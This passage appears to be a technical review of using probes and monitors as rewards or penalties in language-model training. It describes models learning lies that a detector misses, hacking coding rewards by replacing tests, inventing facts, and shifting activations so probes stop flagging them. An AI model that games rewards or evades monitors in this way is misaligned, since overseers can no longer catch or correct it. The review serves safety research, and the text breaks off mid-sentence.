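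The results during training suggest why the team needed μ. After 60 steps, the model properly retracted about 50% of the false claims that the probes had caught, up from 13%, but it corrected only 3%, down from 4%. Retracting a claim was the easiest way to earn a reward. By the end of training, at step 360, the model retracted 36% and corrected 17%. The total was about the same, but more of the interventions told the user what was true.

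### What the 58% consists of

The headline result, a 58% reduction in false claims on 999 test prompts, is for the trained model running with the monitoring harness, which flags claims and inserts interventions into the answer as the model writes it. For each flagged claim, the model writes 32 interventions. The harness takes the most common action among them and picks the intervention with the highest probe score for that action, a method called best-of-32 sampling. The team also reports detailed results, averaged over three seeds, from which readers can calculate counts per answer.

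| | False claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 |
| Trained model without the harness | 15.8 |
| Trained model with interventions inserted | 9.6 |
| After counting what the interventions fix and spoil | 7.4 |

The trained model alone accounts for 10 of the 58 percentage points. Training rewarded only the interventions, so this improvement in ordinary answers is a side effect. The number of claims per answer fell only from 63.6 to 63.4, so the model didn't improve by saying less.

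Another 35 points come from the effect of inserted interventions on the rest of the answer. The model doesn't build on an error it has just withdrawn, and it seems to become more careful. The last 13 points are the net effect on the flagged claims themselves, where the interventions resolve about 3.1 false claims per answer and spoil about 0.9 true ones. A retracted claim counts as resolved even though the reader still sees it before the retraction.

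Much of the benefit doesn't require training. The original model, in the same harness and writing one intervention per flagged claim, achieves a reduction of about 31%. The trained model achieves about 57% under the same conditions, so reinforcement learning adds about 26 points. Best-of-32 sampling adds only one or two more. A developer who deployed the trained model without the harness would get the 10% reduction.

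The reward also taught the model to abandon true claims that the probes wrongly flagged, which the developers presumably didn't want. The original model stood by such claims 37% of the time, but the trained model did so about 0.1% of the time. The model learned this because keeping a claim always earned 0 in training, whether or not the claim was true. The damage is limited because the probes wrongly flag only about one claim per answer. But users can no longer judge whether a flag was right by whether the model defends the claim.

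In about 3% of answers, a mistaken intervention disrupted the rest of the text. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the model wrote that it knew of no such case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had written. The team expects that training with inserted interventions would fix this, but hasn't tested it.

Gemini produced the labels for the probes and also graded the final results. If Gemini made a systematic mistake, the probes will have learned it, training may have exploited it, and the evaluation will have missed it. The team reduced this risk by checking more than 500 examples by hand.

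### Cost and general ability

The team estimates that computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost $3,818, from 12.43 hours on 128 graphics processors at $2.40 an hour each. Using Gemini as the judge would have meant 32,768 checks per step, or $344,064 for web searches alone at $35 per thousand. The probes were therefore about 90 times cheaper to run. (Goodfire's post gives a cost of roughly $2,500 for about 360 steps, which is hard to reconcile with the higher figure for 300.)

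Neither figure includes the cost of the labels needed to fit the probes. Gemini checked 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded 660,000 interventions. If these requests also cost $35 per thousand, the total would be about $58,000. On that rough estimate, the first training run would be five to six times cheaper with probes, and the advantage would grow with each run that reused them.

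A simpler alternative is to ask Gemma to grade the interventions in words. When the team chose among 256 of the untrained model's interventions by probe score, the chosen interventions dealt properly with 34% of the false claims that the harness caught, compared with 22% when the team chose by Gemma's written grades. In an earlier version of the project, the team used such grades as the reward, and the model came to state more false facts. These results are good evidence that the probes extract information that Gemma doesn't put into words when asked, which is the main reason to use an internal signal here.

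The trained model scored within one point of the original on nine of ten standard benchmarks. On the tenth, MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Its score rose from 72.3 to 73.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and fell from 23.3 to 23.0 on the harder MATH benchmark. The MATH scores are weak evidence that the model kept its ability. Google reports 83.8 for the same original model, so the team's test set-up measured little of what the model can do. In a blind comparison of ordinary answers, Gemini picked the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

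### Did the probes still work?

The classification and localisation probes were not used to score the interventions, and they still worked well after training. When run on each model's own activations, they detected 62% of the original model's false claims and 61% of the trained model's. In the trained model's ordinary answers, 88% of the claims they flagged were false.

The reward probes are the harder test because training had pushed the model to score well on them. The team used these probes to choose among 32 interventions from the trained model, once using activations from the frozen copy and once using activations from the trained model itself.

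| Source of activations | Claims corrected | Claims properly retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | 22.7% | 32.7% |
| Trained model | 22.9% | 32.4% |

The two sets of activations led to almost equally good choices. So the probes' ranking of interventions still held after 360 steps, and a user needn't keep the original model in memory to apply the probes. Goodfire concludes that training changed the model's behaviour more easily than its representations.

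But the probes could still be less accurate on text the trained model writes, even if the two sets of activations agree well. Best-of-32 sampling raised the share of caught claims handled properly from 17% to 31% before training, but only from 52% to 55% afterwards. Training may already have removed most of the failures the reward probes could detect, so that many of those left were ones they couldn't. This evidence is only suggestive, because part of the difference comes from the vote on which action to take. Measuring the probes' AUROC on fresh, independently labelled interventions from the trained model would settle whether they are still as accurate.

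The probes made errors that training could reward. In one example, the correction probe gave a failed correction a score of 0.785, while a retraction can receive at most about 0.62. The model would then get a higher reward for a convincing false correction than for an honest admission of doubt. Even with best-of-32 sampling, the model mishandled 42% of the false claims that the harness caught.

*Features as Rewards* also reports no run with the reward probes on the live model, so its results don't show how much of the stability came from the frozen copy. The KL penalty was fairly weak, with a coefficient of 0.02, and the team replaced the reference model with the current one every 192 steps, which let the trained model move further from the original. The team accepts that evasion might appear with more training. In their task, the model could also always say honestly that it didn't know,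 and it was well rewarded for doing so.

### When a successful lie earns more than the truth

Cundy and Gleave studied a harder case in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They imagined a developer with two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers prefer a lie to the truth because they don't notice the lie, while expensive ones check carefully and prefer the truth. A lie detector decides which responses the expensive labellers see.

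Their dataset, DolusChat, contains about 65,000 prompts, each with background facts, a question, and one truthful and one deceptive response. In one prompt, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it. The detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, fitted on 5% of the data, with correct labels.

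Cundy and Gleave then simulated the labellers' choices on the rest of the data. A truthful response was worth 1, a lie that the detector caught was worth −1, and a lie that it missed was worth 2. They turned these values into noisy preferences with the formula

P(the lie wins) = exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth)).

A missed lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time. A caught lie wins 12% of the time by this formula, although the paper gives about 5%.

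Cundy and Gleave used the preferences to train the model with DPO, or to fit a reward model whose scores they used in GRPO, so the probe's score never entered the reward directly. They ran the detector only on the dataset's responses, using the original model's activations, so any evasion had to come from what the trained model wrote, not from shifts in its activations.

#### The detector's recall

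With GRPO, how often the model lied depended sharply on the detector's recall, the share of lies it catches. A model trained with a detector that had 95% recall lied in 8% of its responses. With 57% recall, the model lied in 93%, and almost all of these lies would have passed the detector used in training. The change came at around 70% recall.

The values explain why this is worse than it may look. If a model can't tell which lies the detector will miss, and the detector's recall is t, an average lie is worth

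−1 × t + 2 × (1 − t) = 2 − 3t.

Lying blindly earns less on average than the 1 point for the truth whenever t is above one third, and only 0.29 points at 57% recall. The models lied anyway, so they must have learned to favour the kinds of lie that the detector misses. This training selects among texts without putting direct pressure on the activations.

Higher recall brings more false alarms. This detector caught about 68% of lies at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and about 91% at 1%, but catching more than 99% required a rate above 10%. A developer can tolerate more false alarms here than in a deployed monitor, because an expensive labeller reviews each flagged response, and an honest response flagged by mistake keeps its value.

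Cundy and Gleave also tried to avoid that expense by marking down every flagged response without review. At 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, this saves 48,600 expert labels on 120,000 responses. In preliminary tests, it worked about as well at moderate recall, but lying became more common again when recall rose above 90%. They suggest that the additional false alarms give the reward model more information about how the detector behaves.

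#### Exploration

DPO produced much more honest models. With a detector at 82% recall, the DPO model lied in 15% of its responses, and the rate stayed below 25% across realistic levels of recall. Lying rose gradually as recall fell, without the sudden change seen under GRPO.

DPO doesn't explore, so a model trained with it can learn how often the labels favour lies in general but gets little information about which features make a particular lie score as truthful. Under GRPO, the model wrote eight responses to each prompt. Once the probe scored a lie among them as truthful, training could reinforce that response and make similar ones more likely.

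The comparison also depends on how well the reward model has learned the detector's mistakes. To imitate a more capable reward model, Cundy and Gleave fitted a second one to the exact values of 2, 1 and −1 instead of the noisy preferences. The detector's recall then had to be about 15 percentage points higher before GRPO produced honest models, because a better reward model follows the labels more closely and the labels reward undetected lies.

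#### The KL penalty

The strength of the KL penalty mattered more when the detector had lower recall. At about 68% recall, models trained with a coefficient β below 0.05 lied undetected in about 90% of their responses, and the rate of lying fell towards zero as β increased. At about 91% recall, β made much less difference. With DPO at a similar recall, lying stayed below 10% whatever the coefficient.

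This fits the formula for the optimum of reinforcement learning, in which a larger β weakens the effect of any advantage in reward. The effect of the KL penalty also depends on the model it is measured against. Cundy and Gleave used a model that mostly told the truth, so staying close to it meant staying mostly honest. If the original model were dishonest, the same penalty would tend to keep the trained model dishonest.

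With very small coefficients, the models' responses also became formulaic, so a developer who read a sample would notice that something had gone wrong. Many lies from the model trained at 57% recall still scored well above truthful responses, though below the detector's threshold. A lower threshold would have caught them but also produced more false alarms.

#### How far the thresholds carry over

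Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector recall above 90%, training without exploration where possible, a strong KL penalty for diverging from an honest model, and monitors that played no part in the labelling. The directions of these effects are more trustworthy than the numbers, because the experiments used one dataset, simulated labellers and models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the test prompts resembled those used to fit the detector. The probe in *AgentDecept* caught 57% of deceptive runs at a 2% false-positive rate, which would fall in the range where GRPO produced models that lied, but the recall needed to avoid this could be quite different for AI agents.

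The reward for an undetected lie may matter more than any of these settings. In Goodfire's experiment, a false claim earned more than a retraction only when the probe erred in the claim's favour, whereas Cundy and Gleave's labels rewarded every lie the probe missed. Goodfire's model stayed useful even with a weaker KL penalty and a training method that explores. This suggests that the incentive explains much of the difference in results, although the tasks, models and probes also differed.

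It is also unclear whether larger models would lie more or less, because Cundy and Gleave trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found no clear trend in how much they lied. The lie detector's AUROC rose from 0.981 on a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.995 on one with 70 billion, which should allow high recall with fewer false positives. But a larger reward model may need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses, and developers of reasoning models have been using smaller KL coefficients.

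## Penalising reward hacking with internal and external monitors

Goodfire ran its probes on a frozen copy of the model, and Cundy and Gleave ran their detector only on stored responses. Wong and colleagues instead tested probes that read the model as it trained. They compared these probes with text judges, language models that read an answer and rate how much it games the scoring. Both kinds of monitor reduced the reward for answers that looked like reward hacking.

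### Three tasks with loopholes

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and had it answer without writing out its reasoning first. They ran each condition with ten random seeds, which mainly change the order of the training data. The KL coefficient was 0.001, a twentieth of Goodfire's already weak 0.02. They did not prompt or fine-tune the model to cheat beforehand, so any hacking came from the training itself.

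Most of the experiments used a coding task made up of 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. A flaw in the set-up let the model's program replace the tests with its own, so a wrong program could earn the same 3.5 points as a correct one. Wong and colleagues counted a run as hacking if such programs began to outnumber correct ones, or if the share of correct answers fell below half its starting level.

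In the medical chat task, the model answered patients who hinted at a diagnosis, and the hinted diagnosis was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a mistaken patient. In the third task, the model wrote one-paragraph biographies and earned reward for detail, correctness and quality. Detail counted double, and the model learned to invent facts.

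The probes were small networks trained on data from outside these tasks. The coding probe, for example, was trained on examples of deception, flattery and deliberate underperformance. The standard judge was Qwen3 235B, a much larger model, whose instructions described reward hacking in general but didn't mention the loophole. In the basic coding set-up, a flagged answer lost 3 points.

Every coding run without a monitor ended in hacking, and so did most runs with a penalty from the probe or the judge. Models trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than before training, and those trained against the probe solved slightly fewer. Both groups did far worse than models trained on the same problems without the loophole.

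### Random and systematic errors

To find out why the monitors failed, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The simulated monitors' mistakes therefore followed no pattern that the model could learn.

The average rewards show what a 90% monitor does. A hack earns 3.5 points if the monitor misses it and 0.5 if the monitor catches it, so the average is

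0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

When hacking typically broke out, the model could solve about 35% of the problems honestly. If the monitor also wrongly flags 10% of all honest attempts, an honest attempt earns

0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Honest work therefore gets a higher reward on average. The averages below come from the same calculation for the other monitors. For the real ones, it uses their error rates on stored answers before training.

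| Monitor | Hacks caught | Honest answers flagged | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

In training, simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both in suppressing hacking and in how well the model learned to code. From the figures above, one would expect the judge to work better than the 70% monitor, because hacking and honest work earn almost the same reward under the judge, while hacking earns much more under the 70% monitor. However, the real monitors' mistakes depended on what the answer looked like, so training could favour the hacks they missed. Over the first three seeds, the judge's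 accuracy fell by 43%, and judges not used in training also lost accuracy.

A monitor with 70% accuracy is still not good enough. If its errors are random and the penalty is 3 points, its accuracy must exceed 82.5% before honest attempts with a 35% success rate earn more reward than hacking. At 70% accuracy, the penalty would have to be about 4.9 points. The probe also missed half of the hacks before training, so its failure is weaker evidence about error structure than the judge's.

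Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals and built errors into an otherwise perfect answer checker. Accepting a wrong answer has the same effect as a monitor missing a hack. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. So did rejecting correct answers in a particular format, because the model learned to use another format. But when the checker accepted wrong answers that shared some feature, learning stalled at a lower level or collapsed.

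The checker's initial error rate didn't predict whether training would stall or collapse. In one condition, the checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, and learning stalled. In another, it accepted errors in only one direction, so it made fewer mistakes at first, but the results were worse. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided errors pushed the model towards consistently over- or underestimating. Using a perfect checker at every tenth step largely repaired the stalled runs, but preventing a collapse took a perfect checker at every second step.

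Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty reward checks and also concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors can still do serious damage. In one experiment they cite, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned almost as well as usual with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed at 30%.

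Wong and colleagues' comparison of judges shows that testing a judge on stored answers can reveal little about how well it will work in training. Before training, Qwen3 235B and another large model, GLM 5.1, each caught 67% of hacks, with overall accuracies of 86% and 85%. Qwen3-4B solved 19.4% of the test problems after training against GLM 5.1 and 12.7% after training against Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Letting a judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

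### Drift without a gradient through the probe

When a probe reads the activations of the model being trained, its recall can fall for two reasons. The model may write hacks that the probe would have missed from the start, which Wong and colleagues call *semantic evasion*. Or the model's activations may change so that the same text scores lower, which is *representation evasion*. They measure representation evasion by *representation drift*, the probe's score on the trained model's activations minus its score on the original model's activations for the same text. If an answer scores 0.7 on the original model and 0.4 on the trained model, the drift is −0.3.

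In the runs with a probe penalty, semantic evasion appeared first. Drift appeared only after hacking had become common, so it did not enable the hacking. A developer who examined only the finished model would find both and might get the order wrong.

Probes fitted on the task itself did better at suppressing hacking. Wong and colleagues fitted a probe to hacks from three unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty. There was no hacking in the repeat runs, and the average drift was zero. On seven new seeds the probe still suppressed hacking, but the drift averaged −0.32, at least as large as the −0.24 for the original probe. Few developers would have the budget to train a model once just to build a probe and then train it again.

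A very sensitive version of the original probe gave a more worrying result. In one run it flagged about 60% of answers at first. The model never started hacking, so all of these were false alarms. By step 400 the probe flagged almost nothing, and the drift averaged −0.2. When Wong and colleagues then tested the probe on stored hacks, its recall had dropped from 89% to 48%. The model's outputs showed no sign of a problem, but the developer had lost much of the ability to detect later hacking.

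Wong and colleagues conclude that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to teach a model to shift its representations. They contrast this with earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues, in which models did so when training optimised directly against a probe in the loss. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because standard reinforcement learning can shift activations as a by-product, without optimising them directly. It is still disputed whether the penalty specifically pushes those shifts towards evading the probe.

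The location of the drift is some evidence that the penalty contributed to it. The penalty used a probe on layer 22, and drift was large there, smaller at layer 18 and absent at layer 9, while scores at layers 27 and 35 rose slightly. But Wong and colleagues had chosen the layer where the probe worked best. If a model that hacks constantly stops representing hacking as deceptive, a deception probe's scores would fall most at that layer even if nothing in training targeted it.

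That explanation doesn't fit the run with the sensitive probe, which had no hacks for the model to get used to. In that run, the penalty may have discouraged whatever made honest answers set off false alarms. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing the drift with that in unmonitored runs, where probes can also lose accuracy. A developer could no longer use the probe as a test either way, but the remedy might differ. Moving the probe to another layer could help if the drift is limited to certain layers, but would do little if the model no longer represents hacking as deceptive.

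### How much of the reward the monitor controls

A light penalty may be too weak to discourage hacking, while a heavy one can make a low monitor score the easiest way to earn reward. Wong and colleagues measure the weight of a monitor by its *monitor reward dominance*, the size of its penalty relative to the rest of the reward:

D = average penalty / average reward for correctness and format,

taken over the first 20 steps, before hacking begins. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of answers and deducts 3 points from each, an average penalty of 0.15. If 20% of the answers are correct and all of them compile, the rest of the reward averages 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 = 1.1, so D is about 0.14. Doubling the penalty or flagging twice as many answers doubles D.

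Higher dominance went with less hacking across monitor configurations, with a correlation of −0.65. Among the probes, it also went with more negative drift (a correlation of −0.24), which is harmful because it means that the probe has become less likely to flag the same text. Squaring the correlations suggests that dominance accounts for about 42% of the variation in hacking and 6% of the variation in drift. On these figures, higher dominance reduces hacking fairly dependably, but its effect on drift is much harder to predict. The judges' dominance never exceeded 0.15, so the experiment can't show whether the same trade-off applies to them.

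When the penalty was small or the monitor's recall was low, the models learned to hack without evading the monitor, because the occasional penalties reduced their reward only slightly.

A *progressive penalty* grows in proportion to the monitor's score, while a *thresholded penalty* deducts the full 3 points above a cut-off and nothing below it. For an answer that scores 0.4 when the cut-off is 0.48, the thresholded penalty is zero and the progressive one is 1.2 points. Under the progressive penalty, the model therefore gains reward from every small reduction in the score, even on honest answers that the monitor would never have flagged.

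When Wong and colleagues doubled the weight of the progressive probe penalty, 40% of the runs degenerated, meaning the model stopped producing correct programs. This is unsurprising, because at that weight a correct program with a probe score of 0.5 loses 3 of its 3.5 points, leaving it with the same reward as a useless program that compiles and has a probe score of zero. The useless program is much easier to write. Across the coding runs that degenerated while training against a probe, drift averaged −0.62, far more than in ordinary hacking runs. Degeneration was otherwise rare, with 12 cases in 670 runs overall, two of which had a different cause.

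### Penalising an answer or dropping it

Screening drops flagged answers instead of penalising them. Screening with probes eliminated representation drift, but some runs still produced reward hacking because training continued to reinforce hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Screening with judges brought no benefit.

Screening can fail even with perfect labels. When Wong and colleagues screened with the true labels, four of ten runs still ended in hacking. They counted a program as a hack only if it replaced the tests and failed the real ones. Programs that replaced the tests but solved the problem stayed in the data and earned full reward, so training kept reinforcing test replacement and nothing discouraged it. A monitor that flags too many programs can help here because it also removes many of these.

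Other work doesn't settle on one method, but the results are consistent with how good each monitor was. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking in a small coding testbed, found that a flat penalty on detected hacks suppressed hacking and preserved task performance. Larger penalties also reduced hacking on two other coding benchmarks, from 38% to 15% and from 14% to 3%. But the penalties relied on knowing the true reward or whether an answer was really a hack. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tested a weak monitor that could detect some hacks but never others. Penalising the detectable hacks produced models with a high rate of undetectable ones.

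Outside language models, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared the two methods in an algorithm that forecasts how an experience would change an agent's behaviour and rejects the experience if the change would be harmful. Discarding the rejected experiences worked better than giving them large negative rewards. This was because the penalties also kept the agent from learning the harmful behaviour in the forecasts, which made the forecasts less reliable. This problem is specific to the algorithm, so the result only weakly supports screening in language models.

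A penalty is therefore better when a developer can identify hacks reliably, because it teaches the model to avoid them. When the monitor is a probe on the live model, screening protects the probe better than a penalty does, but it controls the behaviour only if the probe has high recall.

### Easier problems

Whether hacking earns more than honest work also depends on how often honest attempts succeed. With the 90% random monitor, if the model can solve 20% of the problems, an honest attempt earns 0.8 points on average, the same as a hack. If the model can solve 49%, an honest attempt earns 1.67.

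Wong and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the hard problems with easier ones. The original model solved 20% of the hard set, 38% of a medium set and 49% of an easy set. Without a monitor, all runs on the hard set hacked, compared with 60% on the easy set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later on average. Runs with probes and judges followed the same pattern.

Average rewards can't explain the unmonitored result, since an undetected hack still earns more on average than an honest attempt, which may fail. GRPO reinforces an answer according to how far its reward exceeds its group's average. If one of 16 answers hacks and the other 15 fail, the hack earns about 2.8 points more than the average. If eight of the others are correct, its lead over the average shrinks to about 1.3 points, and training reinforces those eight answers too.

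Wong and colleagues doubled the length of the easy runs to 800 steps to test whether easier problems had only postponed the hacking. The rates of hacking barely changed, so easier problems seem to prevent some of it. But developers often train on hard problems because the model can't solve them yet.

### Medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more hacks and added easier examples. They also used the probes for screening instead of penalties and switched to a more capable judge.

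The probe performed poorly in medical chat, with an AUROC of 0.65. At its first threshold, it caught 18% of the hacks in a set of stored answers. The lower threshold caught 75% but also flagged 48% of the acceptable answers. The improved design still cut hacking by 22.4 percentage points compared with no monitor, down to the level of models trained without the loophole, and medical accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. The basic probe penalty had not reduced hacking. Screening can work with so many false alarms because wrongly flagging an answer removes some training data but doesn't teach the model to avoid good answers. The improved judge cut hacking by 23.2 points with no loss of accuracy.

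The probe was much less effective on biographies. Even the improved design reduced hacking by only about 9 points, while the improved judge reduced it by 86.2 points.

| Model | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Trained without the loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Trained with the loophole, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| With the improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
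| With the improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The probe caught 68% of the hacks in stored examples but only about 30% of those that emerged as hacking took hold. Removing the easier examples or the screening slightly improved the probe's results, so neither recommendation held for this task. The judge stopped the model from padding its biographies with invented facts, but correctness was still well below the level reached by training without the loophole.

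Goodfire's probes for false claims did far better than Wong and colleagues' biography probe, but Goodfire had fitted them to its own model's answers to similar questions. The biography probe was fitted to a general dataset of hallucinations and had an AUROC of only 0.68. Its failure is better evidence against using a probe away from the data it was fitted on than against using probes to reduce false claims in general. The biography probe also had to counteract a reward that counted detail double, while Goodfire's model could earn reward by withdrawing a claim.

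The improved results partly depend on knowledge a developer may not have, because Wong and colleagues chose the new probe thresholds using examples of the hacks they wanted to prevent. They suggest that a developer could instead set the threshold by the share of answers flagged in the first 15 to 20 steps, but they did not use that method for these results.

All of these experiments used one 4-billion-parameter model, on tasks with known loopholes and ways to check for them. Larger models might find more sophisticated hacks, and their developers would rarely have labels for all of them. A small independent experiment, *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, found that the hacks that emerge in checkable tasks tend to be lazy and obvious. Its model almost never produced subtle hacks, so training had almost none to reinforce. A fair test of probes would need tasks where the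 model sometimes hacks in ways that a good text judge misses, with labels from an independent source.

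## Changing activations or training data instead of scoring them

Penalties and screening both depend on a score for every answer the model writes, and Wong and colleagues' models learned to write hacks that scored low. A developer who knows which direction carries an unwanted trait can instead remove that direction from the activations during training, add it to them, or use it to choose the training data. Removing or adding the direction doesn't reward the model for a low score, so training doesn't directly encourage the model to hide the trait from a probe.

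Researchers have mostly tested these methods on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code made roughly 20% of its responses misaligned. A model can fit this training data by writing insecure code, without misbehaving more widely. Nanda expects internal signals to be most useful in cases like this.

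### Removing a direction during training

*Concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes a direction throughout fine-tuning. For a direction v of length 1, it replaces each activation h with

h − (v·h)v.

Researchers use the same formula to test whether a finished model needs a direction, but here they remove the direction during training. Suppose v = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4). Later layers receive (0, 4), so they can't learn to use anything that lies along v. The gradient passes back through the same formula. If it would otherwise be (2, 1), earlier layers receive (0, 1), which doesn't push them to strengthen the trait along v. After training, the developer stops removing the direction.

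Casademunt and colleagues took their directions from sparse autoencoders and from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, the principal component directions cut emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

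In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt found smaller effects when they removed a "persona" direction associated with misalignment, but they also tested removing a random direction as a control. When they trained a small set of added weights, removing the persona direction lowered misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model still learned the coding task. Removing a random direction lowered it only to 4.4%. When they trained all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model, removing the persona direction cut misalignment by about half, from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction made no difference. The benefit therefore came from removing that particular direction rather than from disturbing the activations.

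A developer could also stop training earlier. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) saved copies of models during 40 steps of training on insecure code. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding skill before misalignment appeared. According to the paper, CAFT offers a better trade-off but requires interpretability work on each model. Early stopping avoids that work, but the developer needs a behavioural test that shows when misalignment begins.

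### Adding a direction during training

Chen and colleagues proposed the opposite intervention in 2025. They compute a *persona vector*, the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a trait, such as sycophancy, and when it doesn't. In *preventative steering*, they add this vector to the activations during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards.

It seems odd to prevent a trait by adding it, but a small calculation shows why this can work. Suppose the training data call for one unit of sycophancy. The weights supply w units and the steering supplies m, so training minimises

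½(w + m − 1)².

The minimum is at w = 1 − m. Without steering (m = 0), the weights learn the full unit. With m = 1, the steering supplies all the sycophancy in the data, and the weights learn none. With m = −1, the weights learn two units to overcome the steering, and the finished model is more sycophantic than it would have been without steering.

Drake and Eberstadt saw the last effect. When they trained all of a model's weights while steering it away from the persona direction, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%, whereas steering along a random direction lowered it. They ran only one experiment of this kind, but the result fits the calculation. A developer who assumes that a trait should be subtracted during training could make the problem much worse.

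In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) audited the method on three models. They fine-tuned each on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination, with steering strengths from 0 to 3. Without steering, fine-tuning raised the models' trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. They also tested the models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Trait in the data | Trait score at strength 3 | Harmful requests fulfilled, no steering | Harmful requests fulfilled, strength 3 |
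|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The steering only partly suppressed the traits, and hallucination barely fell in Llama. It did little harm to general ability, as scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 points across steering strengths for any model and trait, and the answers stayed coherent.

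The larger side effect was on refusals. Steering against hallucination made the models less willing to fulfil harmful requests, and this effect was far larger than the effect on hallucination itself. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had eroded refusals and that the steering counteracted this. With steering against sycophancy, however, the Llama model fulfilled more harmful requests, and the larger Qwen model's compliance with a different set of unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences may be noise. But a developer who checked only the targeted trait, coherence and general ability would have missed even the large changes.

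### Filtering data and selecting gradients

Data filtering does not edit the activations. One form of it, screening, drops whole answers from the training data. Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to screen training data. A developer can use a probe or a sparse-autoencoder feature to drop individual tokens from the loss instead. If five tokens in a 200-token answer are emoji, token filtering can drop those five and train on the other 195.

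As with screening, the probe needs high recall, including on data from earlier stages of training. But the signal it reads doesn't need to cause the behaviour, because the probe only sorts text, and the developer can inspect what it removes.

Other methods keep all the data but block part of what the model learns from it. Suppose the gradient with respect to an activation is g. Removing the component along v leaves g − (v·g)v, so training doesn't directly push earlier layers to change the activation along v. But the activation still contains v, and later layers can learn to rely on it more. CAFT prevents this by also removing v from the activation. Neither method stops the model from learning the trait along another direction, as happened when McGrath deleted the pirate directions from the gradient.

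*Gradient routing* controls which weights learn from which data by applying a mask that zeroes selected parts of the gradient. A developer could let examples of cheating update only a small block of weights, then delete that block. This method depends on labeled data and on the cheating staying in that block, but the developer doesn't need to know in advance which direction represents cheating.

### Which methods worked in ordinary preference training

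*Anatomy of Post-Training*, a 2026 Goodfire paper by Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, compared several of these methods in a fuller training pipeline, using Dolci, a public dataset for training chatbots. Dolci's preference data teach many behaviours at once, whereas experiments on emergent misalignment usually use narrow data designed to produce one problem.

The team first looked for unwanted behaviors that the data might teach. They ran a sparse autoencoder on about 260,000 pairs of answers and recorded which features were more active in the preferred answers. For groups of features across the dataset, these differences predicted how the model's own answers would change under DPO, with an R² of 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were weaker (R² of 0.58). They found that some examples rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and training on the dataset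 did make the model less resistant to such requests.

Bhalla and colleagues then tried four ways to stop the model from learning such lessons: data filtering, activation steering, reward shaping and *inoculation prompting*. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompt, so the model can learn to show the trait in response to the request instead of adopting it generally. The developer leaves the request out after training.

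*Reward shaping* subtracts a concept's score from the reward. In DPO, this is equivalent to changing the loss for a pair to

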